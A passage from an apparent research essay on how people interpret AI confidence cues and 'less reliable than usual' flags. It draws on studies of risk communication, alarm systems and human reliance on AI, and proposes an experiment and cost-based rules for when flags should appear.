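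Some of the evidence Schwartz called for now exists. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information* (Bayne, Fairey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies that gave people estimates of their actual cancer risk. Immediately afterwards, 87% could repeat the figure correctly, but only 44% thought it matched their own risk. So Schwartz is right that people can know a number without believing it. But most of those who disagreed with the figure thought their risk was higher, so "above average" would push many of them further from the truth. In the three studies that the reviewers could combine, people given the comparison as well as the figure were no more accurate about their own risk than people given the figure alone.

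One small experiment in the review gives Schwartz some support. It involved 62 female undergraduates who greatly overestimated their risk of breast cancer. Those who received only their own results lowered their average estimate from 48.1% to 26.8%. Those who also read about two other women and their risk factors lowered theirs from 44.8% to 16.9%, much closer to the calculated risk of about 11%. Both groups had seen a rating of their risk from "much lower" to "much higher" than average, so any extra benefit came from the descriptions of particular women. Comparative information can therefore improve a judgment, but the combined studies give little reason to expect that it usually will.

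Klein's drivers are harder for Schwartz to defend. If careful driving prevents the same proportion of accidents at any level of risk, it prevents twice as many at 60% as at 30%, so someone who thinks the effort worthwhile at 30% should think so even more at 60%. Schwartz prefers to judge reasoning by whether it gets people what they want. By that test, people who want to avoid accidents reason badly if a comparison makes them less careful when their risk is twice as high. The exception would be someone who cares more about beating the average than about avoiding a crash, and there can't be many such people.

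The case for giving a comparison is stronger for an AI's answers than it was for the pill. The women in Fagerlin and colleagues' experiment already had an exact figure for their own risk, but a user who sees only "less reliable than usual" has no such figure. The flag is therefore evidence about the probability of an error, which makes it relevant even by the strictest definition.

The baseline can matter even to a user who knows that the answer is 60% likely to be right. If 90% is usual for such questions, something about this one is making the assistant less reliable, and it may be worth rewording the question or supplying a missing document. If 60% is usual, trying again with the same assistant will probably not help, and it makes more sense to look elsewhere. The comparison helps the user choose what to do next, whereas knowing the average woman's risk could not help someone decide whether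 to take a pill. Whether to trust the answer as it stands still depends on the 60%.

### What should carry over to AI answers

The problems with numbers and words should carry over, because they don't depend on the subject. A user with no idea how often an assistant is right about drug interactions is much like a parent with no idea how many children develop diabetes. Most users probably know even less about an assistant's record than patients know about common diseases, and the record changes with each new model. Users are also likely to neglect the size of a comparison, since people did so with both health risks and court evidence.

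The emotional reactions in the health studies may not apply to AI. Participants were told about their own bodies or their own driving, and it is slightly insulting to hear that you drive worse than average. Few users will feel insulted when an assistant does worse than usual. The comparison could therefore affect them less, but they could also be less defensive. Defensiveness seems to make people discount bad news, so without it warnings would work better for AI than for disease. The exceptions will be users who badly want the answer to be true, as someone with a worrying symptom might.

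People may also accept an AI's percentage more readily than a figure for their own cancer risk. Patients can weigh a doctor's estimate against their family history and their fears. A user asking about an unfamiliar subject has much less to compare with a figure like "60% likely to be right", though an expert may have plenty.

The other difference is that a patient typically hears a risk estimate once and may never find out whether it was a good one. Someone who uses an assistant every day sees hundreds of answers and catches some of the mistakes, so they could learn the baseline from experience. A programmer whose code fails to run will learn it fairly quickly, but someone asking an assistant about drug interactions may never discover which answers were wrong, and so keep interpreting "less reliable than usual" relative to a baseline that is too high.

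## How do people use accuracy figures and confidence cues from AI systems?

Someone who overestimates an AI's typical accuracy on a task will trust an answer too much even after a warning. In experiments, people have overestimated this accuracy in some settings and underestimated it in others, so a developer can't fix the problem by making every warning stronger.

### The baselines people start from

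*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) tested how people judge language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

The researchers measured two gaps between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. The narrower discrimination gap is the more encouraging result for flags, because making people more suspicious of every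 answer could close the calibration gap without helping them see which answers to suspect.

*To Err Is AI!* (2024) found that people underestimated an AI's accuracy. Its 234 participants worked through two batches of ten tasks with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. On average, they guessed that it got about 5.8 out of 10 right in each batch, and they thought they did better with its advice than it did alone. They were actually right 64% of the time, so they would have done better by always following its advice.

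People may give an AI too much credit when they have little else to go on, and too little when they think they can do the task themselves. Either mistake would distort how they read a flag that an answer is less reliable than usual. For example, if an AI is usually right 80% of the time and the odds of being right on a flagged answer are a sixth of usual, the answer has a 40% chance of being right. Someone who thinks the AI is usually right only 58% of the time will infer 19%.

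People also use how hard a task is for humans to judge whether an AI can do it. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) points out that this can mislead them, because an AI may succeed at a task most people find hard and fail at one almost anyone could do. For example, ChatGPT had passed a business school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Newer models fail at different things, but users who judge by human difficulty will still tend to overestimate an AI's reliability on tasks that look trivial and underestimate it on tasks that look advanced.

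An AI's answer can raise people's confidence even without a confidence cue. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

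The AI in these experiments was wrong by design, so the results don't show whether following an AI helps on ordinary questions. They do suggest that people need something to prompt them to ask whether an answer is good enough to use.

### What people learn by watching an AI

Users might correct a bad baseline by seeing how often the AI is right, but only if they find out which answers were right. Without that feedback, people use other signs. Lu and Yin ran three experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they know little about its performance. Participants' reliance depended on how often the model agreed with them on tasks where they felt confident. This effect changed once they saw figures for the model's overall performance. Similarly, a user with no record of an assistant's answers on drug interactions may judge it by its answers on cooking or football, where the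 baseline could be very different.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports an experiment in which 577 people made diagrams using an AI with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People used the AI less when it made more errors. The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. People may therefore notice that an AI fails often without paying much attention to which tasks it fails on. They need that information to set a separate baseline for each task class.

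### Telling people how often an AI is right

The obvious remedy is to state the baseline. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested this in 2019, before chatbots were common, by having participants make predictions with help from a machine-learning model. Trust in the model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with what they observed. A published baseline is therefore likely to lose influence if users' own experience contradicts it.

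Stating an accuracy figure can also lead people to trust an AI when they shouldn't. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) describes an earlier finding that any statement of accuracy made people rely more on an AI, even a figure of 50% on questions with two possible answers. That is no better than a coin toss, so it gives no reason to rely on the AI. Perhaps people took the presence of a figure as a sign of quality.

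Making the accuracy figure easier to understand may not be enough. A study by He and Buijsman used familiar analogies to explain an AI's stated accuracy, then had people predict loan outcomes. Analogies can make the figure clearer, but they didn't lead people to rely on the AI appropriately. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own ability, as those in *To Err Is AI!* did. If so, users also need to know how often they would be right without the AI, which a message about the AI can't tell them.

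Welsch (2026), in *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"*, reports on 917 people who worked on 12 planning and organising problems. Some used an ordinary AI assistant, while others used one with a reliability card for each task, contrasting replies, pause points or a period of reflection after each problem. The cards and the contrasting replies reduced estimation error and overconfidence. They also improved how well people's confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones across all the answers taken together. But the experiment didn't establish that they improved this separation on average within individual problems, or that they improved task performance.

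Information about a whole task can produce this pattern without helping anyone spot a wrong answer. Suppose ten people solve an easy problem and ten solve a hard one. Nine get the easy one right, and all ten say they are 90% confident. Five get the hard one right, and all ten say they are 50% confident. Across both problems, their confidence has an AUROC of about 0.74, because most of the errors are on the hard problem. Within either problem it is exactly 0.5, because everyone gave the same figure. A baseline can likewise show users that drug questions are riskier than unit conversions, but they need the flag to identify which answer about drugs is wrong.

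A warning about a specific kind of task can lower trust in AI without giving a number. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of AI, in a study of 500 people who were considering using AI for health information. Some cards described the risks in general terms and others applied them to health, and half of the groups also learned how the technology causes the risks. Overall, the cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the disclaimer, and the health-specific cards lowered it further.

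They did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on AI, which was the other aim. Only people who did better on a two-question test of AI knowledge became more confident, while those who did worse lost more trust. Participants' preferences between AI and web search also shifted for medical questions and for help with impairments, but not for emotional companionship, where people still preferred AI. Zhou and colleagues asked people how sure they felt about relying on AI, not whether they relied on it when they should have, so some people's trust may have fallen too far.

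More specific descriptions have done better. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases within a task. This could raise people's combined accuracy with the AI by helping them identify its failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. These descriptions come close to relative reports, since they pick out cases where an AI does better or worse than usual. However, people had to learn and recognise the groups, whereas a flag would match cases to groups for them. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) show one way to automate this. They trained a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no rules, on the mistakes of a model that predicts income, so that the system could indicate where it might err.

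### Cues on individual answers

People say they want to know when an answer is doubtful. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health and medical advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. Most people looked for information online or read the chatbot's sources. So an assistant that states its confidence only when asked will seldom state it.

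The same researchers then showed each of 5,151 adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some answers were badly wrong. The incorrect labetalol answer gave a typical starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw no cue, while others saw sources, a confidence cue or both. The confidence cues were either high or low, and one version gave them as percentages (85% or 30%).

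On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62. This difference is tiny, even though the cues should have pushed ratings in opposite directions, and it did not vary significantly with the design of the cue. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so people were little better at spotting errors themselves. Initial trust was lowest with percentages and highest with verbal labels.

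The type of cue stopped affecting trust once participants learned whether the answer was right. This doesn't show that the cues were useless, because someone asking about a drug usually has to act without knowing whether the answer is right. However, the researchers asked how much people would trust the chatbot's responses in general, so participants could have given credit to a chatbot that labeled a wrong answer as low-confidence.

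Trust fell especially far when the chatbot expressed high confidence and then gave a wrong answer. This may be partly because trust started higher, but interview participants also said that such mistakes would put them off using the chatbot. Each person saw only one answer, so nobody could learn how well "high confidence" predicted a correct answer or what was usual for that chatbot.

A good confidence cue is more useful to people who see many answers. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Cabitza) reports an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that badly calibrated scores make it harder for people to rely on AI appropriately, and that people have trouble noticing the miscalibration. If users can't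 tell that a percentage is inflated, they probably can't tell that a flag is unreliable either.

The format of a confidence figure may matter as much as its accuracy. Cao and colleagues had people screen 15 images of skin lesions, three of them cancerous, with an AI that classified 12 of the 15 correctly. One group saw no confidence figure. The others saw the AI's raw percentage, a corrected percentage, or the corrected figure as a frequency, meaning how often the AI is right about similar cases. The corrected percentage had no significant advantage over the raw one. People who saw the frequency adjusted their reliance on the AI better and were less attached to their first impression. The correction had only reduced the average calibration error from 0.11 to 0.06 on 50 test images, so people were unlikely to notice it over 15 cases.

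More detailed cues have had some unwelcome effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading that was darker on words the model was less certain of. The shading made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays didn't increase agreement but lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and the scores for each step also made them check the web less. No version reliably improved accuracy.

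The shaded words are the closest thing to a relative cue in these experiments, because the shading compares parts of an answer with each other. Participants may have assumed the unshaded words were safe, but this is a guess, and the quality of the scores may also have mattered. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the scores typical of current methods, which often give wrong answers high confidence, so following the cues closely would not necessarily have led to better decisions.

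The effect of a verbal cue can depend on its wording. In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, as summarised by Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. The two phrases mean much the same thing, so the exact wording of a flag would need testing too.

Models also use such words differently from people. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected an average of 336 human ratings for each of 115 expressions of uncertainty, and found that models often use words such as "possible" to express far less uncertainty than people take them to mean. When the researchers interpreted GPT-4o's phrases as people do, the resulting confidence did worse than chance at separating right from wrong answers on one set of maths problems. A developer could instead measure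 how often a model's answers are right when it uses a given phrase, and would need to do the same for "less reliable than usual".

A cue that reduces people's trust in an AI's wrong answers can also reduce their trust in its right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of changing how 400 people relied on AI advice about logic questions and numerical estimates. Highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance, but it also made people reject more correct answers. Counting only the wrong answers people accepted would have made the highlighting look successful.

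*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave too little weight to AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information. Yet they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. If an assistant says it is "more reliable than usual", people might therefore check its answers less without trusting them much more, even when more trust is warranted.

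### Showing the baseline and the answer's confidence together

A user who sees both a model's overall accuracy and its confidence in a given prediction can work out how far the two differ. Rechkemmer and Yin tested how people respond to having both figures. According to Cao and colleagues, the confidence percentage had only a limited effect on how much people relied on the model when they also knew its accuracy.

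Rechkemmer and Yin's result suggests that an overall figure can still influence users who also see a cue that changes from one prediction to the next. This fits poorly with the infection graphs in the previous section, which suggested that users would watch the cue and neglect the baseline. A percentage is also less striking than a rising line, so a flag that appears only occasionally might attract more attention. The two results leave it unclear which part of "usually right 90% of the time, but 15 points less likely here" would influence an AI user more.

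None of the experiments described here compares relative with absolute cues from an AI, so the arguments for either policy depend partly on analogies with evidence from health and the courts.

### A direct test

An experiment could settle much of this by giving everyone the same answers and changing only the message. It could build on a study by Erlei and Gadiraju, in which 240 participants used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI had a fixed accuracy for each kind of task. A test of relative cues could use two kinds of task like these, with the following invented figures.

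| Task class | Share of its answers | Chance of being right | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (baseline 90%) | Three quarters | 95% | +5 points |
| Easy (baseline 90%) | One quarter | 75% | −15 points |
| Hard (baseline 60%) | Three quarters | 55% | −5 points |
| Hard (baseline 60%) | One quarter | 75% | +15 points |

Both classes contain answers that are 75% likely to be right. These would be flagged as less reliable than usual in the easy class and more reliable than usual in the hard class, although people should treat them the same way. If flags appeared only when an answer's reliability differed from what is usual for its class by 10 points or more, a quarter of the answers in each class would get one.

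The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of five groups:

1. No cue.
2. An absolute figure on every answer, such as "75% likely to be right".
3. The same absolute figure, but only on answers that qualify for a flag.
4. A relative figure on every answer, such as "15 points less likely to be right than usual for this kind of task".
5. The same relative figure, but only on answers that qualify for a flag.

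Groups 2 and 4 would see messages equally often, as would groups 3 and 5, so any difference within either pair would come from the comparison with the baseline. The difference between groups 4 and 5 would show the effect of reporting only departures from the baseline. All the messages use numbers, so a preference for figures over words can't affect the result, and none gives a reason.

Half of each group would learn the baselines before starting, phrased as "right about 90 times in 100" and "right about 60 times in 100". The other half would guess them. The researchers should ask everyone for their own estimate of both baselines at the start and the end, because people can remember a figure without believing it.

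Participants would first answer each question alone, then see the AI's answer and decide whether to accept it, keep their own or pay to have it checked. The researchers could then measure overreliance and underreliance separately. Participants would also estimate the chance that the AI's answer was right. From these estimates, the researchers could calculate calibration and the AUROC within each task class, so that they don't mistake participants' knowledge of which class is hard for an ability to spot errors.

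Paying people according to their answers would give them a reason to use the messages well. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one loses 30, and a check costs 8 cents and always finds the right answer. If *p* is the chance that the AI's answer is right, accepting it earns 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30 cents on average. Checking earns 10 − 8 = 2 cents, so accepting is better only when *p* is above 80%. If we ignore people's own answers, the best policy is to accept the ordinary answers in the easy class and check everything else.

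With equal numbers of questions from each class, the average earnings per question would be:

| What the user does | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 cents |
| Checks only answers flagged as less reliable than usual | 0.25 cents |
| Checks every answer | 2 cents |
| Knows the baselines, sees no cues, and checks the whole hard class | 4 cents |
| Knows the baselines and uses the relative figures correctly | 4.25 cents |
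| Uses an absolute figure on every answer correctly | 4.25 cents |

People who obey the warnings but don't know the baselines earn almost nothing from them, because they keep accepting ordinary answers in the hard class. The warnings add only a quarter of a cent for people who do know the baselines. Other payoffs would change these amounts, and the researchers should include some that make large departures from the baseline more costly to miss. Otherwise, earnings could look much the same even if one kind of message was much easier to understand than another.

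The clearest test would be to compare the two sets of 75% answers. If people who know the baselines still check the "15 points less" answers more often than the "15 points more" ones, the comparison with what is typical is misleading them as it misled Klein's drivers. If only people without the baselines make this mistake, developers could probably fix it by printing the baseline next to the flag. If relative figures lead to worse decisions even among people who know and believe the baselines, a developer with a corrected absolute figure should show that instead.

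Such a test would need many participants. In Warren and colleagues' study, accuracy ratings differed by about 0.16 standard deviations between high and low confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small between two groups, researchers would need roughly 600 people in each, or 6,000 for all ten combinations of message and baseline knowledge. Having each person judge many answers should reduce that number.

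The main test should wait until the end to tell participants which answers were right, since people who ask about drugs or the law often don't find out. A second version could tell them after every question, as programmers find out by running the code. If participants without the baselines then caught up with those who had them over a few dozen answers, flags would be safe to introduce first in coding tools, even without a published baseline.

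## When should a flag appear, and what does its absence tell the user?

A flag helps if it leads people to check the answers that need checking and leave the rest alone. Which answers need checking depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

### The user's rule

Let *c* be the cost of checking an answer and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, in the same units. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, accepting it unchecked costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. A check that always finds the error costs *c*, whether or not there was an error to find. Checking is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*, so the user should:

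check when *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

Suppose an assistant writes a spreadsheet formula. Testing it takes two minutes, and fixing an unnoticed mistake later would take twenty. Then *c*/*L* is 0.1, and the user should test any formula with less than a 90% chance of being right. If the test would catch only half of the mistakes, it would save half as much time on average, so the threshold drops to 80%.

The baseline doesn't appear in this rule, although it can help the user estimate *p*.

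### Two answers that a flag gets wrong

Suppose the assistant's formulas are right 99% of the time and its answers about tax rules 60% of the time, with *c*/*L* at 0.1 for both. One formula handles an unusual date format and has a 95% chance of being right. One tax answer is typical, with a 60% chance. If a flag appears when an answer is at least 3 points below the baseline for its type, the user sees a flag on the formula, which is above the 90% line, but not on the tax answer, which is far below it.

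The second mistake is worse. Suppose a user loses 1 unit of value by checking an answer and 10 by missing an error. A user who checks the formula because of the flag loses 1 unit to avoid an average loss of 0.5. A user who accepts the tax answer without checking it saves 1 unit but loses 4 on average.

Flagging only larger departures from the baseline would remove the unneeded flag on the formula. With a threshold of 9 points, flags in the 99% class would start at the 90% line. No threshold would flag the tax answer, because its reliability matches its baseline.

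A defender of relative reports could reply that the assistant can state the baseline whenever the conversation moves to a new type of task, or that it can consider both its level of reliability and the departure from the baseline before warning the user. The table applies several versions of relative reporting to the same two answers.

| Rule | Formula: 95% in a 99% class (no check needed) | Tax answer: 60% in a 60% class (check needed) |
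|---|---|---|
| Warn if 3 points or more below the baseline | Needless warning | No warning |
| Warn if below 90% *and* 3 points below the baseline | Correctly silent | No warning |
| Warn if below 90% *or* 3 points below the baseline | Needless warning | Correct warning |
| Warn if below 90% | Correctly silent | Correct warning |
| State each baseline, and the size of any departure | Flag, but the user can work out 95% | Silent, but the user knows to check |

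Stating the baselines works only if the flag also shows how far the AI's reliability is from them. The user can then subtract 4 from 99 and apply the rule, but the two numbers together amount to an absolute figure.

Combining level and departure does worse than using the level alone. But using the level alone would put a warning under nearly every tax answer, making the warning no more useful than a general disclaimer.

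A better combination would be to tell the user once, when they enter a task class, whether its answers usually need checking, and then flag only answers whose reliability is on the other side of the 90% threshold from the baseline. The formula would get no flag, since 95% and 99% are both above 90%. The tax answer would need none, because the user would already know to check it. The migraine answer from the original pharmacy example would get a flag, because its reliability fell from the 92% baseline to 80%.

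However, this depends on the threshold, which depends on the user. A student revising for a quiz might put *c*/*L* for a drug question at 0.5 and accept any reliability above 50%. A patient about to take the tablet might put it at 0.01 and want 99%. The developer has to guess the user's threshold, ask for it, or give a reliability figure and let each user decide.

### What silence conveys

In the later variant of the pharmacy example, where the baseline is 90%, 60 of the 100 flagged answers are right, and 840 of the 900 unflagged answers (93.3%) are right. In general, if a share *f* of answers are flagged and a share *q* of those are right, the accuracy of the unflagged answers is (*b* − *fq*)/(1 − *f*), where *b* is the baseline.

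The absence of a flag should raise the user's confidence from 90% to 93.3%. This is a small change, and 60 of the 100 errors are unflagged, but the flags are still worth having. If a check counts as a loss of 1 and an uncaught error as a loss of 10, the total loss is 1,000 whether the user accepts all 1,000 answers or checks them all. Checking only the flagged answers reduces it to 700, with 100 from the checks and 600 from the remaining errors. A user who needs 95% confidence should still check the unflagged answers.

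The absence of a flag is less informative when flags are rarer. If the assistant flagged only 1 answer in 100, and 60% of the flagged answers were again correct, the unflagged answers would be 90.3% accurate, hardly better than the baseline.

These figures assume that the assistant assessed every answer. If it could assess only half of them, no flag could mean either that the answer was assessed and has an estimated 93.3% chance of being right, or that it was never assessed. The unassessed answers might well be worse than average, since unfamiliar questions are presumably harder both to answer and to assess.

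Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this ambiguity with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their second experiment, 1,568 American social media users decided which of 32 political headlines, half of them false, they would consider sharing. One group saw "FALSE" stamped on 12 of the 16 false headlines and had been told that a headline without a stamp might be true or unchecked. Even so, 38.3% of this group thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check. The group was willing to share 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% in a group that saw no stamps.

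Their inference was reasonable. Half of all the headlines were true, compared with 16 of the 20 unstamped ones, so a missing stamp was good evidence that a headline was true. But it misled them about the four false headlines that had no stamp.

In a third group, 12 of the true headlines also carried a "TRUE" stamp. Only 16.0% of this group thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, and willingness to share the unstamped false ones fell to 26.9%.

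Labels on AI-generated images have a similar but weaker effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Labelling three of those six lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.019. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports, from two experiments with 11,044 people, that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

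A developer could avoid the problem by marking the answers that the assistant did not assess. If there are few of them, labeling each one "reliability not assessed" would add much less clutter than putting a mark of approval under every ordinary answer.

### False alarms and missed faults

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is carrying on as normal when there is none. For a user of an AI assistant, compliance would mean checking a flagged answer, and reliance would mean accepting an unflagged one.

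In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students steer a cursor towards a moving target while watching a gauge for faults. Some students had no alarm, and the others had one of three alarms, which performed as follows over 80 trials.

| Alarm | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Average response to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
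| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |

Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it as fast as those with the perfect one, because it was always right when it sounded. False alarms slowed people down, which is the "cry wolf" effect. The students who got false alarms also steered worse during silent periods than those with the perfect alarm, apparently because they were still watching the gauge. They could have trusted the silence, since their alarm never missed a fault.

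If AI users react in the same way, too many flags on correct answers will also make them check unflagged answers they could have accepted. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found a similar effect when the perceived risk was high. People whose system was prone to false alarms re-checked more often whether or not it had raised an alarm, though there were only about eight students per group.

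Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found no such effect on reliance in four experiments with 256 people. But they varied how often alarms were right by changing how common faults were. For the people who had the most false alarms, silence was also the most accurate, so they had good reason to rely on it. The students' results are therefore better evidence on this point.

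Manzey and colleagues' experiments are more useful for deciding how accurate a flag must be. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system judged the quality of each container. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 containers, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all alarms when 70% or 90% were true. Of the 35 participants in groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms.

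Ignoring the alarms was often sensible. Both kinds of mistake counted equally in the payoffs, so when fewer than half the alarms were true and people couldn't check them, the best policy was to ignore them all. Another 16 people answered some alarms and ignored others, although they couldn't tell which were true. If an AI user checked a random 40 of the 100 flagged drug answers because 40% of flags are justified, they would miss 24 of the 40 errors.

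In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm in about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, most people checked almost every one. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little. Adding another task had a larger effect. The group with 10% true alarms then left most alarms unanswered, though checking was still the most common response in the group with 30% true alarms.

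The checks also took time from other work. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, people completed about 61 orders in a parallel task, compared with 75 when they could not check.

### When people trust silence too much

People who trust an alerting aid too much stop looking for the problems it misses. Alberdi et al. (2009) list "complacency" and "over-reliance" among the names for this.

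In one of Manzey and colleagues' groups, 93% of containers that triggered no alarm were fine, almost the same accuracy of silence as in the pharmacy example. When participants could check these containers, they checked about 40% of them, but only about 9% when they also had the extra task to do. A busy user will probably accept nearly every unflagged answer, which is reasonable when *c*/*L* is 0.1 but not for the patient who needs 99% accuracy.

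Knowing that an alarm misses faults can prevent complacency. Dixon and colleagues told the students with the miss-prone alarm to expect misses, and those students caught nearly all the faults it missed. An assistant that flags only 40 of its 100 errors should therefore tell users that it doesn't flag most of its errors. One sentence when the user first turns flags on might be enough, although people could forget it.

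### Graded alarms and repeated warnings

Alarm designers have tried to reduce the cry-wolf effect by splitting alarms into levels, so that operators know how likely each one is to be true. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three alarm systems using 44 students and the same simulated plant. Each system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, and the students could not check whether an alert was true.

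| System | Type of alert | Share of alerts that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two levels | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Stronger warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three levels | Weaker warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with two levels of alert than with one, and fewest with three. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and the number of missed faults didn't fall significantly. However, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which reports an experiment with student pilots, found no advantage in grading the alerts.

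The last row of the table suggests that if people ignore the weaker warnings, the system might as well omit them. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that their students had treated the three levels as one alarm with a stricter threshold. They also cite earlier work by Merkel and Wiczorek, in which a stricter threshold made people comply more with alarms without changing the total number of misses. I expect people would also ignore "slightly less reliable than usual" on an AI's answer, so a developer should probably leave it out.

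Frequent warnings might also fail through habituation, in which people stop noticing a message simply because they have seen it so often. The plant experiments give some evidence that this isn't the main problem, at least over short periods. The fault-detection and false-alarm rates of Manzey and colleagues' system imply that it sounded about 73 times per 100 containers for the group in which 90% of alarms were true, and about 42 times for the group in which 10% were. In the first experiment, the group with more alarms answered nearly all of them, while the group with fewer ignored most of theirs.

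But those sessions lasted less than an hour, and people use assistants for months. *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025) reports a pilot study that made ChatGPT's error disclaimer more prominent. People took longer to respond and did more to monitor and adjust their own work. The disclaimer was the same under every answer, so its effect may fade as people get used to seeing it.

### How often flags should appear

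By the cost rule, a flagged answer is worth checking if its chance of being wrong exceeds *c*/*L*. With *c*/*L* at 0.1, checking is worthwhile even if nearly 90% of flagged answers are correct. People may not be willing to check when so many flags are false alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but became slow when only 25% were.

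On that evidence, about four in ten flagged answers should be wrong if users are busy or checking is difficult. The later pharmacy example just meets this standard, but the original doesn't, because only 20 of its 100 flagged answers are wrong. Those flags would be worth heeding when *c*/*L* is 0.1, but users might learn to ignore them. The flag on the 95% formula is worse, since 19 of every 20 flags like it would appear on correct answers.

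This standard limits how many flags an assistant can show. If at least a share *w* of flagged answers must be wrong, the assistant can flag no more than (1 − *b*)/*w* of all answers, because only 1 − *b* of them are wrong. With *w* at 40%, the limit is 25% of answers in a class with a 90% baseline and 2.5% in a class with a 99% baseline. An assistant could reach these limits only if it caught every error. If it caught four errors in ten, as in the pharmacy example, it could flag at most 10% of answers in the first class and 1% in the second. A fixed quota of flags for all task classes would therefore produce mostly false alarms in the classes where the assistant is most accurate.

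Where mistakes are very harmful, a developer will want to flag more answers than this. The plant experiments suggest that the developer should also make each flag easier to check, for instance by putting the relevant source passage next to it. People in those experiments tolerated a great many false alarms when they could settle each one in a few seconds. However, their check was always right, and an AI user's check will seldom be as conclusive.

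### Are favourable flags worth showing?

A favourable flag is worth at most *c*, because it can save the user a check, while a warning can be worth up to *L* − *c* by saving them from an error. Suppose again that *c* = 1 and *L* = 10. Telling a user that a tax answer has a 95% chance of being right saves 0.5 on average if they would otherwise have checked it. If the chance is 60% and they would otherwise have accepted the answer, a warning saves 3.

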